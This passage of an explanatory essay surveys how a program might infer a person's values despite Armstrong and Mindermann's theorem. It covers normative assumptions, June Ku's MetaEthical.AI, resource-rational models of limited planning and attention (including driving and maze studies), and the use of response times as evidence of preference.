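Even with that assumption, hesitation is evidence only against the idea that the dieter acts without needing to think. A person who loves cake might take half a minute to choose between an éclair and a fruit tart. The test also doesn't apply to quick habits, where a mistake may involve no hesitation.

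### A resource-rational prior on planners

Armstrong and Mindermann briefly consider resource rationality. They say it might allow researchers to redefine many biases as the best use of limited computation in the environments where our ancestors lived. It could then provide a prior on planners, meaning the probabilities an observer assigns to different ways of deciding before seeing any behaviour. But they think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case".

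A prior of this type would give very little probability to the indifferent and anti-greedy planners, since neither makes good use of limited mental resources. It could also help with the 28 purchases. If separate experiments showed that people resist temptation less well after a tiring day, and the dieter bought cake mainly on such days, the prior would make it more probable that the purchases were the mistakes. Someone could still claim that the dieter just likes cake more when tired, and many people do want comforting food after a bad day. So even a good prior on planners needs additional assumptions about how much a person's wants can vary.

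The objection about evolution concerns what justifies the prior. We can expect a person's methods of deciding to be good only if some process has adapted them to a goal. If that process was natural selection, the methods may serve the dieter badly, as an inherited taste for sugar does. Childhood development and experience, which Lieder and Griffiths also credit, adapt a person's methods to things the person finds rewarding. The objection is weaker for these processes, since pleasure and pain matter to people in a way that their number of descendants may not. It still has some force, because the taste of cake reinforces the dieter's choices at the bakery, and the dieter may care more about their health.

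### Looking inside the brain

The theorem applies to people who observe only behaviour, so an obvious reply is to look at the brain as well. Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to discuss this. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing so confidently that he may hold the only two cards that would beat it. She could fold, but she chooses to call and compare hands.

Alice may call because she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or she may call because she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the stronger one. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. If it estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when the chance was above one half, she would seem to want money. If it estimated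 the chance from Bob's behaviour and called when it was *below* one half, she would seem to want to seduce Bob.

This works only if we know that a variable called "chance of winning" stands for the chance of winning. Brains lack the labels that programmers give their variables. Another of Armstrong's essays, *Learning human preferences*, distinguishes between knowing what an agent does, knowing its internal mechanism, and also knowing which parts of that mechanism are beliefs, preferences or something else. A scan might show that a group of the dieter's brain cells becomes active whenever cake is in view, but not whether to label that activity a desire or an urge the dieter would prefer not to have.

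Armstrong gives a starker example in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. An agent presses one button over and over. If an outsider presses a separate button marked X, the agent switches to another button, and pressing X again switches it back. We know the entire mechanism, yet pressing X could be like brain surgery that forces the agent to act against its wishes, releasing it from a tiresome social duty, or changing which button gives it pleasure. Each interpretation assigns the agent a different reward function.

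The example may be too simple to settle the matter for people. The agent has no internal parts that could support one interpretation over another, whereas a human brain has separate systems for habit, memory and imagining the future. Knowing which of these produced a purchase would tell us a lot about how the dieter decided. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it wouldn't, unless we also had a rule for inferring beliefs, preferences and biases from the brain's state. With such a rule, a brain scan would be much more useful than a record of purchases, but we couldn't get the rule from the scan itself.

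### Using cases where the goal is known

We could also begin with people whose goals we already know. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept the theorem and conclude that a program must either assume how people turn goals into behaviour or learn this from examples with known rewards. They train a neural network on such examples to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a separate model of the planner. In simulated robot tasks, the network could infer goals even from behaviour that was very bad at achieving them.

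This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the known rewards are information that behaviour alone doesn't contain. The method works if the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. In a laboratory, the experimenter can tell a participant to reach a certain square, or pay them for each point, and treat that as the participant's goal. Applying the results to the dieter means assuming that people make mistakes about cake in the same way as they do about points. To check this, we would need cases in which we already knew whether a person wanted cake.

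### Normative assumptions

People often agree about what others want and when they are making a mistake. If a buyer's social security number leads them to pay more for chocolate, almost everyone would call that a mistake rather than a sign that the buyer values matching prices to numbers. Yet the theorem applies to human observers as much as to computers. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions", as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, make one pair of planner and reward function more credible than another when both predict the same behaviour.

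Armstrong suggests drawing such an assumption from regret, in the everyday sense. We might assume that people who express regret usually mean it. If the dieter says "I wish I hadn't" on the way home, this assumption favours the explanation that they gave in to temptation over the explanation that they like cake. The remark can't favour either explanation without the assumption, because it is just more behaviour, and under the greedy pair the dieter simply wanted to say those words.

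The assumption also has exceptions. The dieter might say the same thing to please a friend who is also on a diet. In Armstrong's example, someone receives a present from a beloved but formal relative, and we wouldn't take their thanks as proof that they like it. We could ask people when they mean what they say about their regrets, but then we would be assuming that they know the answer and give it truthfully.

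Shared judgements are least helpful where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. They also cite work by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If an argument can change whether someone considers a choice a mistake, we have to decide when to ask people which of their choices are mistakes and what they should hear first.

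Normative assumptions need not be arbitrary. The assumption that people don't value matching prices to their social security numbers is about as safe as any assumption about human beings. We can also test combinations of assumptions against each other. If the dieter's regrets, detours and promises to friends are all evidence of temptation, anyone who claims the dieter really wants cake has to explain away all three. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number of assumptions will be enough, with data supplying the rest, but their theorem doesn't show how many we need.

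### June Ku's proposal

The philosopher June Ku has tried to write such assumptions down precisely enough for a computer. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces her project, MetaEthical.AI, which supposes that we have unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including its adult human brains. Ku uses these to define what each brain believes and values, and then what an AI should do.

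The definition begins with candidate decision algorithms that describe the brain in terms of beliefs and preferences. A candidate has to match the brain's causal structure. Suppose the dieter has just seen the cakes. We could let the brain run for a moment and then translate its new state into beliefs and preferences, or we could translate its current state first and then run the algorithm for one step. A candidate matches only if both routes always give the same result.

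Many candidates could pass this test, so Ku lists further requirements in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. The algorithm should greatly compress the description of how the brain changes from one state to the next, and it should explain as much of the brain as possible. As a form of charity, its beliefs should also obey the laws of probability, and its choices should serve its preferences. The best candidate is the one that best satisfies all these requirements together.

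This combination has advantages over using simplicity or rationality alone. Requiring choices to serve preferences counts against the anti-greedy pair, and requiring the algorithm to explain as much as possible in terms of beliefs and preferences counts against the indifferent one. The causal requirement should also count against the greedy pair, which fits every purchase but leaves out the steps between seeing the cake and buying it. If the dieter's brain represents the taste of the cake, then represents later regret, and then compares the two, an algorithm that only looks up "if cake is visible, buy it" has no matching steps. This is a reason to think a brain scan could help after all, once we accept Ku's requirements as the rule for interpreting it.

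Compression and charity can still conflict, as they did over the stale cake, and deciding how much weight to give each requirement takes a further normative assumption. Someone who gave charity more weight would attribute fewer mistakes to the same brain.

Ku looks for a person's "rational utility function" rather than treating the preferences in the best algorithm as final. This is the utility function the person would arrive at by making better decisions according to their own standards, including standards for what to value. To find it, she would simulate every way the person might develop, giving the most weight to simulations in which the person follows these standards and remains recognisably the same person. She counts changes with other causes, such as noise or bias, as distortions. A commenter asked how she could recognise a distortion, since what is a bias for one person may be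 a taste for another. She answered that a change is a distortion if it doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-level standards for deciding. This test is easy to apply to a dieter who wants to stop wanting cake, but it is less clear which standards would apply to someone who has never thought about whether to want cake.

Ku has written the full procedure as a computer program, but nobody can run it. She says that one part, finding the shortest description, cannot be computed exactly, though an approximation could replace it. The rest is computable in principle but would take an astronomical amount of time. She had automated tests for about 42% of the program's procedures, mostly the easier ones. She intends the program to define what a practical system should approximate, which is useful only if the definition is right.

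In the discussion of her later talk, *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, a commenter challenged the definition. The commenter argued that someone who could calculate the movement of every particle in a brain would predict the person's behaviour perfectly without mentioning beliefs or desires, and asked for whom an account of the dieter in terms of wants is a better explanation. The commenter answered that values belong to our model of a person, and that we should want a machine to model us by our own standards. Earlier in the discussion, Ku had taken the different view that beliefs and desires are real, because a physical state counts as a belief or desire when it plays the right role.

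The commenter's other example was a thermostat in which a metal spring opens and closes a switch. The thermostat warms a cold room if it is connected to a heater, but the same spring does something quite different if it is connected to an air conditioner. To know what the thermostat is for, we have to look at the wiring outside it. Ku thinks that the simplest systems of this kind refer only to their own sensory states, and that a brain can refer to outside things because it reasons about what causes its sensations. The dieter's brain presumably reasons this way about cake, so on Ku's view the dieter can want the cake itself, not just the sensation of eating it.

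## How can a program infer values with a resource-rational model?

A program can infer values despite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem if researchers tell it which planners to consider. They can supply a family of planners that differ in a few limits, such as how far ahead a person thinks or which objects they notice. The program then works out the person's limits and utilities together.

To do this, it lists combinations of a utility function U and a limit L. For each combination, it simulates a person with those wants and that limit, and calculates how probable the observed behaviour would be. It then applies Bayes's rule:

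P(U, L | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | U, L) · P(U, L)

The last term is the prior. To find the probability of a utility function, the program adds up the probabilities of all combinations that include it.

### Overlooking a way through

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a woman who wants coffee. She would prefer to buy it from a bakery in an enclosed courtyard, but she doesn't realise she can get there through an unlocked building, so she goes to a fast food restaurant instead. An observer who assumes she knows about every door will conclude that she likes the restaurant better.

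The researchers turned this into three mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some walls had light blue gaps that a person could walk through but might overlook. One simulated person preferred pink and overlooked the gaps. This person went to the pink goal in the one maze where they could reach it without using a gap, and to the yellow goal in the other two.

The following table shows a simplified version of the inference, assuming that all four combinations are equally plausible at the start and that a person has a 95% chance of going to the goal their combination predicts.

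| Prefers | Notices gaps? | Predicted visits | Probability of the actual visits | Probability of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pink | yes | pink, pink, pink | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 | 0.3% |
| pink | no | pink, yellow, yellow | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857 | 90.3% |
| yellow | yes | yellow, yellow, yellow | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 | 4.8% |
| yellow | no | yellow, yellow, yellow | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 | 4.8% |

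The program assigns a probability of about 90% to this person preferring pink, although they went to yellow in two of the three mazes. If it had assumed that everyone notices the gaps, the probability would have been only 5%. Without the maze where the pink goal is accessible, it would be about 33%, because someone who overlooks the gaps goes to yellow in the other two mazes whatever they prefer.

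Rane and colleagues got the same pattern from a full calculation that used every step of each route. They also showed the routes of four simulated people to 100 participants. For the person in the table, 70% of participants correctly said that pink was the favourite, and at least 98% were right about each of the other three people. The participants' average answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the program that considered gaps and at 0.76 with those of the program that didn't, though each correlation is based on only four averages.

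The instructions told participants that some people overlook the gaps, and that everyone goes to their favourite colour if they think they can reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason with these assumptions, but not that they would have thought of them. The researchers also wrote the two ways of seeing the maze into the program, so it didn't have to generate them. They acknowledge that such a simple list would be inadequate outside the laboratory.

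### Listing biases one at a time

Evans and colleagues, whose agent chose between a doughnut shop and a vegetarian café, also wrote their list by hand. It covered false beliefs, hyperbolic discounting, and whether the agent can foresee its own temptation. An agent they call naive can't foresee it, so it sets out for the café by the shortest route, passes the doughnut shop and goes in. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

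The program inferred the agent's utilities, beliefs, impatience, noisiness and type together. It treated all values within a fixed range as equally plausible and tried every combination on a grid. The naive agent's failure helped the program infer its utilities. Unless the agent is very erratic, the café must be worth more to it than the doughnuts, or it wouldn't have set out in that direction. But the café can't be worth much more, or the agent would have walked past the shop.

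People made similar inferences. In one experiment, each of 120 participants saw the agent take efficient routes to the café twice, and then saw it take either the naive or the sophisticated route. They rated highest the explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the experiment without background information, 71 people wrote their own explanations, few of which fell outside the program's categories. For example, one participant suggested that the agent had been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed.

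A program with a fixed list of biases has to treat any other bias as noise or as something the person wants. Each new bias also needs its own equation and parameters to estimate. A resource-rational model instead starts from a cognitive limit and derives the errors that limit would cause.

For the dieter described earlier, cake brings 5 units of pleasure immediately and 8 units of regret one step later. A program could model the dieter's planning as limited instead of assuming hyperbolic discounting. In this model, a hurried dieter thinks only one step ahead, sees a value of 5, and buys the cake. With time to think two steps ahead, the same dieter sees 5 − 8 = −3 and doesn't buy it. Both models explain the purchases on hurried evenings, but only the model with limited planning implies that an extra minute of thought would change the decision.

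### Inference budgets

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer how far a person searches before acting. They describe an agent in a maze that chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find. In another maze, the route to the orange star is harder to work out but takes no more effort to follow, and the agent chooses the blue star. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead would behave this way. A Boltzmann-rational model can't explain the change, because its predictions depend only on how good each option really is.

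This inference assumes that the agent wants the orange star equally in both mazes. Otherwise, the observer could say that the agent likes blue stars better in complicated mazes. The assumption is easy to accept for stars, but harder to accept for the dieter, who may want cake more on the stressful evenings when they also have less time to think.

In the model, a person draws a budget b, the number of search steps, each time they act. The probability of action a in situation s is

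P(a | s) = Σ P(b | person) · P(a | s, U, b)

where the sum runs over all possible budgets. The program looks for the utilities U and the distribution of budgets that make the recorded actions most probable.

Testing every possible budget would be slow if the program had to plan from scratch for each one. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and give the best answer found so far. A single 20-step search produces the answer for every budget from 1 to 20 steps. The program can therefore test all the budgets in about the time it takes to test the largest.

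The first test used five simulated agents, with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps, in mazes with five exits. The program had to infer both the budgets and the reward for each exit. It then predicted 44% of the agents' moves in new situations, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model with a fixed budget of 20 steps for every agent. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly, whereas the Boltzmann model gave all five agents about the same rationality parameter.

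The program seems to have inferred rewards less well than budgets. Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to the inferred rewards, and they report a comparison with the truth only for budgets. Some errors were unavoidable because the simulated agents chose partly at random. Still, a program can evidently measure someone's limits well but their values less well.

Human data came from a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. A literal speaker might say "purple", while one who thinks about how the listener will interpret the word might say "blue" if another of the colours is more purple. The budget is the number of steps of such reasoning. The program inferred that the weakest players spoke literally and that stronger ones sometimes thought about the listener. When it grouped players by skill, it predicted which colour the speaker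 meant hardly more accurately than the Boltzmann version did (84.0% against 83.9%). When it grouped rounds of the game by difficulty, it was less accurate (82.7% against 83.5%). MIT EECS's *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior*, a news article about the research, reports that the method matched or beat a popular alternative in every experiment, but the comparison by difficulty is an exception.

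In chess, Jacob and colleagues first trained a neural network on about six million human moves to judge positions and suggest likely moves. They then inferred how much additional search best explained the moves of different groups of players. The program correctly predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 42.1% for imitation without search and 43.8% for the best earlier method of modelling differences between players.

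The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents, and in games that allowed more time. Time limits are an independent measure of how much thinking a player can do, so their link with the budgets partly answers the worry that modellers choose cognitive limits to suit their data. But the researchers assumed that everyone was trying to win, so the program didn't infer what the players wanted.

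In the MIT EECS article, Athul Paul Jacob suggests that an assistant could use such a model to step in when a person is about to make a mistake. In chess, what counts as a mistake is clear. The model is only partly resource-rational because it estimates when people stop searching but doesn't determine whether stopping there was worthwhile, whereas the snack model of Callaway and colleagues does.

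### Planning with only some of the objects

People can also save effort by leaving things out of the problem. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call a simplified version of a problem a construal. Their theory, value-guided construal, says which objects a person should include. The value of a construal c is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where |c| is the number of objects in it. To find π_c, we work out the plan that would be best if only those objects existed. We then calculate its utility U in the real situation, where the other objects can still get in the way.

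Suppose a driver wants to overtake a car while another is in the passing lane and a third is parked by the road. Overtaking safely is worth 10, a crash is worth −50, and each car the driver thinks about takes 1 unit of effort, which is subtracted from the total. A driver who thinks only about the car in front pulls out and crashes, for a total of −50 − 1 = −51. A driver who thinks about both moving cars waits for a safe moment and gets 10 − 2 = 8. Thinking about the parked car as well gives 10 − 3 = 7, because it takes more effort and doesn't change the plan. The best construal therefore contains only the two moving cars.

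Ho and colleagues tested the theory of value-guided construal with mazes. In one experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The theory predicted these ratings. In another, 78 people had to remember where obstacles had been. Some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it, so a person who looked only along the route would miss them. The researchers modelled what people remembered using eleven predictors, including several based on ordinary search and on visual features. Removing value-guided construal worsened the model's fit more than removing any other predictor.

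It is less clear how people find the best construal, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves this question open. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that finding the best construal exactly takes more computation than planning with every object. The driver would have to consider the parked car to know that it doesn't matter.

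In Chen and colleagues' alternative, a person imagines moving along a route, looks a little way ahead, and adds an obstacle only when the imagined route is about to run into it. They compared both theories with the earlier maze data. In two experiments where people had to uncover obstacles with a mouse, the new theory's predictions had correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 with what people uncovered, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. In a memory experiment, the two theories' correlations were nearly equal, at 0.95 and 0.93.

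The difference could affect what an observer infers about a person's values. Suppose two routes look equally good at first, but something further along blocks one of them. Value-guided construal predicts that the person always takes the blockage into account, whereas the newer theory predicts that they notice it only if they happen to think of that route first. An observer who uses value-guided construal may therefore conclude that the person rejected a route which that person never considered.

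### Inferring what a driver notices

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, run value-guided construal backwards to infer what a person pays attention to. Their model adds habits of attention to the cost and benefit of noticing each object. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota might look for ice automatically, while someone from southern California might ignore it. The probability that a driver in situation s adopts construal C is

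P(C | s, λ) ∝ exp[VOR(s, C) + Σ λᵢ·φᵢ(s, C)]

Here φᵢ is the number of objects of type i in the construal, such as ice patches, and λᵢ is the driver's bias towards noticing them. A negative λᵢ means the driver tends to ignore them.

The table shows two invented cases. In each, a driver who notices the ice gets 92, minus 1 for the effort. Ignoring the ice lowers the expected result to 88 on an open road and to 60 beside parked cars, where a skid could cause a crash.

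| Where the ice is | Value of noticing it | Value of ignoring it | Chance of noticing, no bias | Chance with a bias of −10 | Chance with a bias of −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open road | 91 | 88 | 95% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| beside parked cars | 91 | 60 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

A driver with a moderate bias overlooks ice only where it is fairly harmless, but one with a strong bias overlooks it everywhere. A list of biases with only the entry "ignores ice" would not distinguish between these drivers.

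To infer the biases from a recorded route ζ, Banerjee and colleagues calculate

P(ζ | λ) = Σ_C P(C | s₁, λ) · Π_t π_C(a_t | s_t)

For each construal C, the program multiplies the probabilities of all the driver's actions, assuming the driver sees only the objects in C. It weights this product by the probability that the driver adopted C in the starting state s₁, then adds up the weighted results for all construals. It then looks for the biases λ that make the recorded routes most probable. This is the general procedure without a prior and with the utilities already known.

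The researchers first tested the program in a small grid world. A simulated driver earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for hitting a parked car or a wall, and lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone. A car on ice had a 40% chance of slipping sideways. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers, each with three biases between −50 and 50, and recorded 125 trips for each driver across 25 roads. The program recovered the biases for ice and cones well but was less accurate for parked cars.

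The second row of the table helps explain this. Any bias from −25 upwards leaves a driver almost certain to notice the dangerous ice, so the observer can't tell from the driver's behaviour which of these biases they have. Similarly, parked cars are so dangerous that most drivers notice them whatever their habits. The observer learns most about someone's attention from objects that are only moderately important.

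### When ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fails

An observer who ignored attention could try to explain the same behaviour by supposing that the driver likes ice. Banerjee and colleagues tested this explanation with 100 trips by a simulated driver who had a bias of −10 for ice. They gave an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning program the true rewards and let it add bonuses for driving on ice and for driving on ice between cones. The program could also adjust how random and how impatient the driver was.

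The original driver crossed two patches of ice between cones about equally often. The program's best-fitting simulated driver mostly crossed only the nearer patch, drove more erratically, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. An assistant that relied on this explanation would assume that the driver was rather unreliable and enjoyed ice, when a warning about the ice would have been enough help.

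The result applies only to the kinds of reward the researchers allowed. As the previous section explained, an observer can always construct a reward function that fits the behaviour, but it would not help on a different road.

### Two hundred and fifteen simulated drivers

Banerjee and colleagues then studied more realistic traffic. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains recordings of real roads, and they chose ten scenes from it in which one car had to merge, change lanes or give way. In a simulator, a neural network drove that car while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. To simulate limited attention, the researchers hid all but one of the other vehicles from the network. In one highway scene, the network drove almost normally when it could see only the vehicle ahead that it needed to pass, but crashed when it could see only an irrelevant vehicle behind it.

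Researchers simulated 215 drivers who differed in three habits of attention, based on where another vehicle was, which way it was facing and whether it was getting closer. Each driver made 80 short trips, about 12 minutes of driving in total. The program recovered the habits reliably.

The 215 drivers were simulated, although the roads and surrounding traffic were real. The program was given the drivers' reward function, so it inferred their attention but not their values. The researchers also used the same model to generate the behaviour and to interpret it, which strongly favoured the method. They say that future work should infer rewards and attention together and test the method on people. They also want to let drivers change what they attend to during a trip. The simulated drivers could not do this, so they would never notice a child who ran into the road halfway through.

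Other recent methods also take the goal as given. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) fixes the goal of a task and uses people's choices and how their responses unfold to infer how they differ in effort. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) infer how quickly someone forgets. Their simulated person has to look at an object in one room, remember it, and walk to whichever end of a corridor has the same object. With a perfect memory, the person looks once and goes straight there. With a 40% chance of forgetting at each step, they look for longer, and with a 70% chance, they go back to check. Someone who forgets immediately guesses without looking.

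An observer who assumes that the guesser has a normal memory would think the guesser doesn't care about reaching the right place. Zhu and colleagues' program could estimate the rate of forgetting from 100 steps or fewer, but it started with the information that the person cared.

### The cost of simulating people

The program has to simulate every way the person might have been thinking, not just the one they used. If three utilities and two limits can each take ten values, there are 100,000 combinations, and the program may have to plan the whole task for each one. Evans and colleagues could try every combination because their map was tiny.

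Construals add to the problem because a scene with 15 other vehicles has 2^15 = 32,768 of them. Banerjee and colleagues considered only those with a single vehicle, which left 15 for such a scene and 166 across all ten scenes. They also used a network that had already learned to drive, so they didn't have to plan separately for each construal. Training such a network takes up to a day on a standard graphics processor. Testing each construal 40 times took about an hour, and inferring one driver's habits then took three and a half minutes on a laptop.

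This shortcut depends on knowing the reward function. A network trained to drive for one reward function can't be used to predict how someone with different values would drive. To infer values as well, researchers would have to train a network for each candidate reward function, or train a single network to act on many different ones.

Zhu and colleagues also prepare a policy in advance for each rate of forgetting. Their program must then track everything the person might remember, and the computation needed to do this exactly grows faster than exponentially with the number of steps. The program instead keeps a limited sample of guesses about the person's memory and gives more weight to those that predict the next action. The computation for each update is then proportional to the number of guesses, the number of steps so far and the number of possible situations, which makes the method fast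 enough for an assistant to use while the person acts.

### Rewards and foresight from human players

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, inferred a reward function and a planning limit from recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method trains several planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different periods, from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds on the highway. Each planner uses a rough estimate of what will follow after its period ends. Another network learns which mixture of planners best matches people's actions in each situation.

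The table shows how often each method's most probable action was the one the player took, in episodes not used for training.

| Method | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| one planner with a fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting the depth vary clearly helps, although imitation still predicts best. The new method also takes 4.0 to 4.4 times as much computing time as the standard one.

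The new method improved prediction but changed the inferred rewards little. On the highway, the rewards from the new and standard methods had a correlation of 0.86, about the same as between two runs of either method. For the road crossing, the correlation was 0.75, slightly lower than between repeated runs. So the improvement in prediction seems to have come mainly from a better account of how players pursued their goals. The correlations don't show which method's rewards were closer to what the players wanted.

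The inferred rewards did differ from a simple count of actions. In all ten types of situation Kim and colleagues examined at the crossing, stepping forward had a higher reward than standing still, yet in six of them the players stood still more often. This makes sense for people who want to get across and are waiting for a gap in the traffic. But standard inverse reinforcement learning gave the same result, so this isn't an advantage of modelling limited foresight.

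Kim and colleagues also checked whether the inferred depth reflects something real about each player. On the highway, players who described themselves as more impulsive changed their depth more when they came close to the car ahead (correlation 0.29). At the road crossing, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. The highway measure also changed considerably when the researchers retrained the model, so this is weak evidence. They suggest putting the same people under time pressure to see whether the inferred depth changes. A similar test for values would change what players earn points for and check whether the inferred rewards change to match.

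## How much more should a deliberate decision count as evidence?

Suppose the dieter buys cake on seven hurried evenings, but stops to think and walks past on three evenings with time to spare. A Boltzmann-rational model with one value of β gives all ten choices equal weight, so an observer using it would infer that the dieter prefers cake. If people choose more reliably when they think for longer, the observer should use a higher β for the three considered choices, which might then outweigh the other seven.

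### Weighting a choice by the care behind it

When β was 1, each purchase of cake multiplied by about 2.7 the odds that cake was better by 1 rather than worse by 1. For any β, the factor is exp(β), the probability of the purchase under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

At β = 0.5 that is a factor of 1.65, and at β = 2 it is 7.39. The exponents add across choices, so one choice at β = 2 counts as much as four at β = 0.5. If the dieter's seven hurried purchases have β = 0.5 and the three considered refusals have β = 2, the purchases contribute 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 in favour of cake and the refusals contribute 3 × 2 = 6 against it. The difference of 2.5 gives odds of about 12 to 1 that the dieter is better off without cake. With β = 1 on every evening, the same record gave odds of 55 to 1 in favour of cake.

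This is an improvement if the dieter was giving in to temptation, but a hurried purchase still counts as evidence for cake, though weaker. Thirteen hurried purchases would outweigh the three refusals. The model also fits the hurried evenings badly. If cake is worse by 1 and β = 0.5, the chance of a purchase is 38%, and the chance of seven in a row is about one in 900. Something seems to pull the hurried dieter towards cake, and lowering β models that pull as noise.

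The observer also needs a reason for the two values of β that doesn't depend on what the dieter chose. An observer who calls the purchases hasty because they disapprove of cake can reach any conclusion they like. Measuring how long each decision took would be more objective.

### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often interpret response times with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person keeps a running total of the evidence for two options. The total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed v, equal to the difference in value between the options, while random noise pushes it back and forth. The person chooses option A when the total reaches an upper bound, +a, and option B when it reaches a lower bound, −a. A more cautious person has bounds further apart.

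Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the formulas for noise with a variance of 1 per unit of time:

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a·v))

mean time = (a/v) · tanh(a·v)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from zero. When the options are equally good, the mean time is a². The first formula is the Boltzmann formula with β = 2a, so greater caution means a higher β. The table below shows some results, with time in the model's own units.

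| Bounds | Difference in value | Better option wins | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| ±1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| ±0.5 | 4 | 98% | 0.12 |
| ±1 | 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 |

Moving the bounds from 0.5 to 1 makes the choice slower and more reliable, as we would expect of careful thought. But the most reliable choice in the table is also the quickest, because the options are far apart in value. The slowest choice is barely more reliable than chance, because the person is almost indifferent.

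If the bounds and the difference in value stay the same, a slow choice is exactly as likely to be right as a quick one. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choice and response time are then statistically independent. Response time is informative only because an observer doesn't know the bounds or the difference in value, and what it indicates depends on which of these the observer is uncertain about.

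Suppose an observer sees a single choice and estimates the probability that the person took the better option. In the first row of the next table, the bounds are ±0.5 and the options differ by either 1 or 4. In the second row, the options differ by 1 and the bounds are either ±0.5 or ±1. The two possibilities in each row are equally likely before the observer sees the choice, and Bayes's rule gives the percentages.

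| What the observer doesn't know | Choice took 0.1 | Choice took 1 |
|---|---|---|
| how far apart the options are | 88% | 73% |
| how cautious the person is | 74% | 87% |

A slow choice can be weaker or stronger evidence of what someone values than a quick one, depending on which choices are being compared. If someone answers a long series of different questions in the same frame of mind, their quick choices are probably the strongest evidence. But if someone answers the same question once in a rush and once at leisure, the slower choice deserves more weight.

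Ordinary people seem to draw similar distinctions. In *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences based on response times* (2021), Gates, Callaway, Ho and Griffiths asked participants to judge what someone else liked from that person's choices and how long each choice took. Participants inferred a stronger preference when the choice was quicker, and used the times to predict choices between new pairs of options. They also took into account whether the person was being cautious or careless.

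### How long to think is also a choice

The drift-diffusion formulas take the bounds as given, whereas a resource-rational model also explains why a person would set them where they do. Echenique and colleagues mention an interpretation by Fudenberg and colleagues, similar to the snack model, in which the person stops when more evidence isn't worth the wait.

For example, suppose the right choice is worth 1 more than the wrong one. If each unit of time spent deciding reduces the payoff by 0.1, bounds of ±1 give an average of 0.88 − 0.08 = 0.80 and bounds of ±0.5 give 0.73 − 0.02 = 0.71, so it is better to be careful. If the person has a train to catch and each unit of time reduces the payoff by 0.5, the same bounds give 0.50 and 0.62, so it is better to be quick. An observer who knows how much the person loses by taking longer can therefore estimate β before seeing the choice, and so avoid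 calling a choice hasty just because it looks wrong.

The stakes matter too. Two minutes is a long time to spend choosing a sandwich, so someone who takes that long is probably close to indifferent. A resource-rational person who accepts a job in two minutes, when they could have taken a week, must have found the decision easy, perhaps because they had already thought about it for months. If the employer demanded an answer within two minutes, we could infer much less from the speed about the strength of the preference.

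This reasoning depends on people stopping deliberation at sensible times, and the evidence for that is mixed. In Krueger and colleagues' betting game, players often bet at random when they should have looked at some of the payoffs first. Someone who accepts a job in two minutes may have found the decision easy or may not have thought enough.

### Habits as stored thought

A person who gave up meat twenty years ago, after months of reading about farming, may turn down a steak in half a second. The habit preserves the result of that earlier thinking. Lieder and Griffiths expect much of people's efficiency to come from past optimisation of this kind, so it would be a mistake to give the refusal little weight because it was quick.

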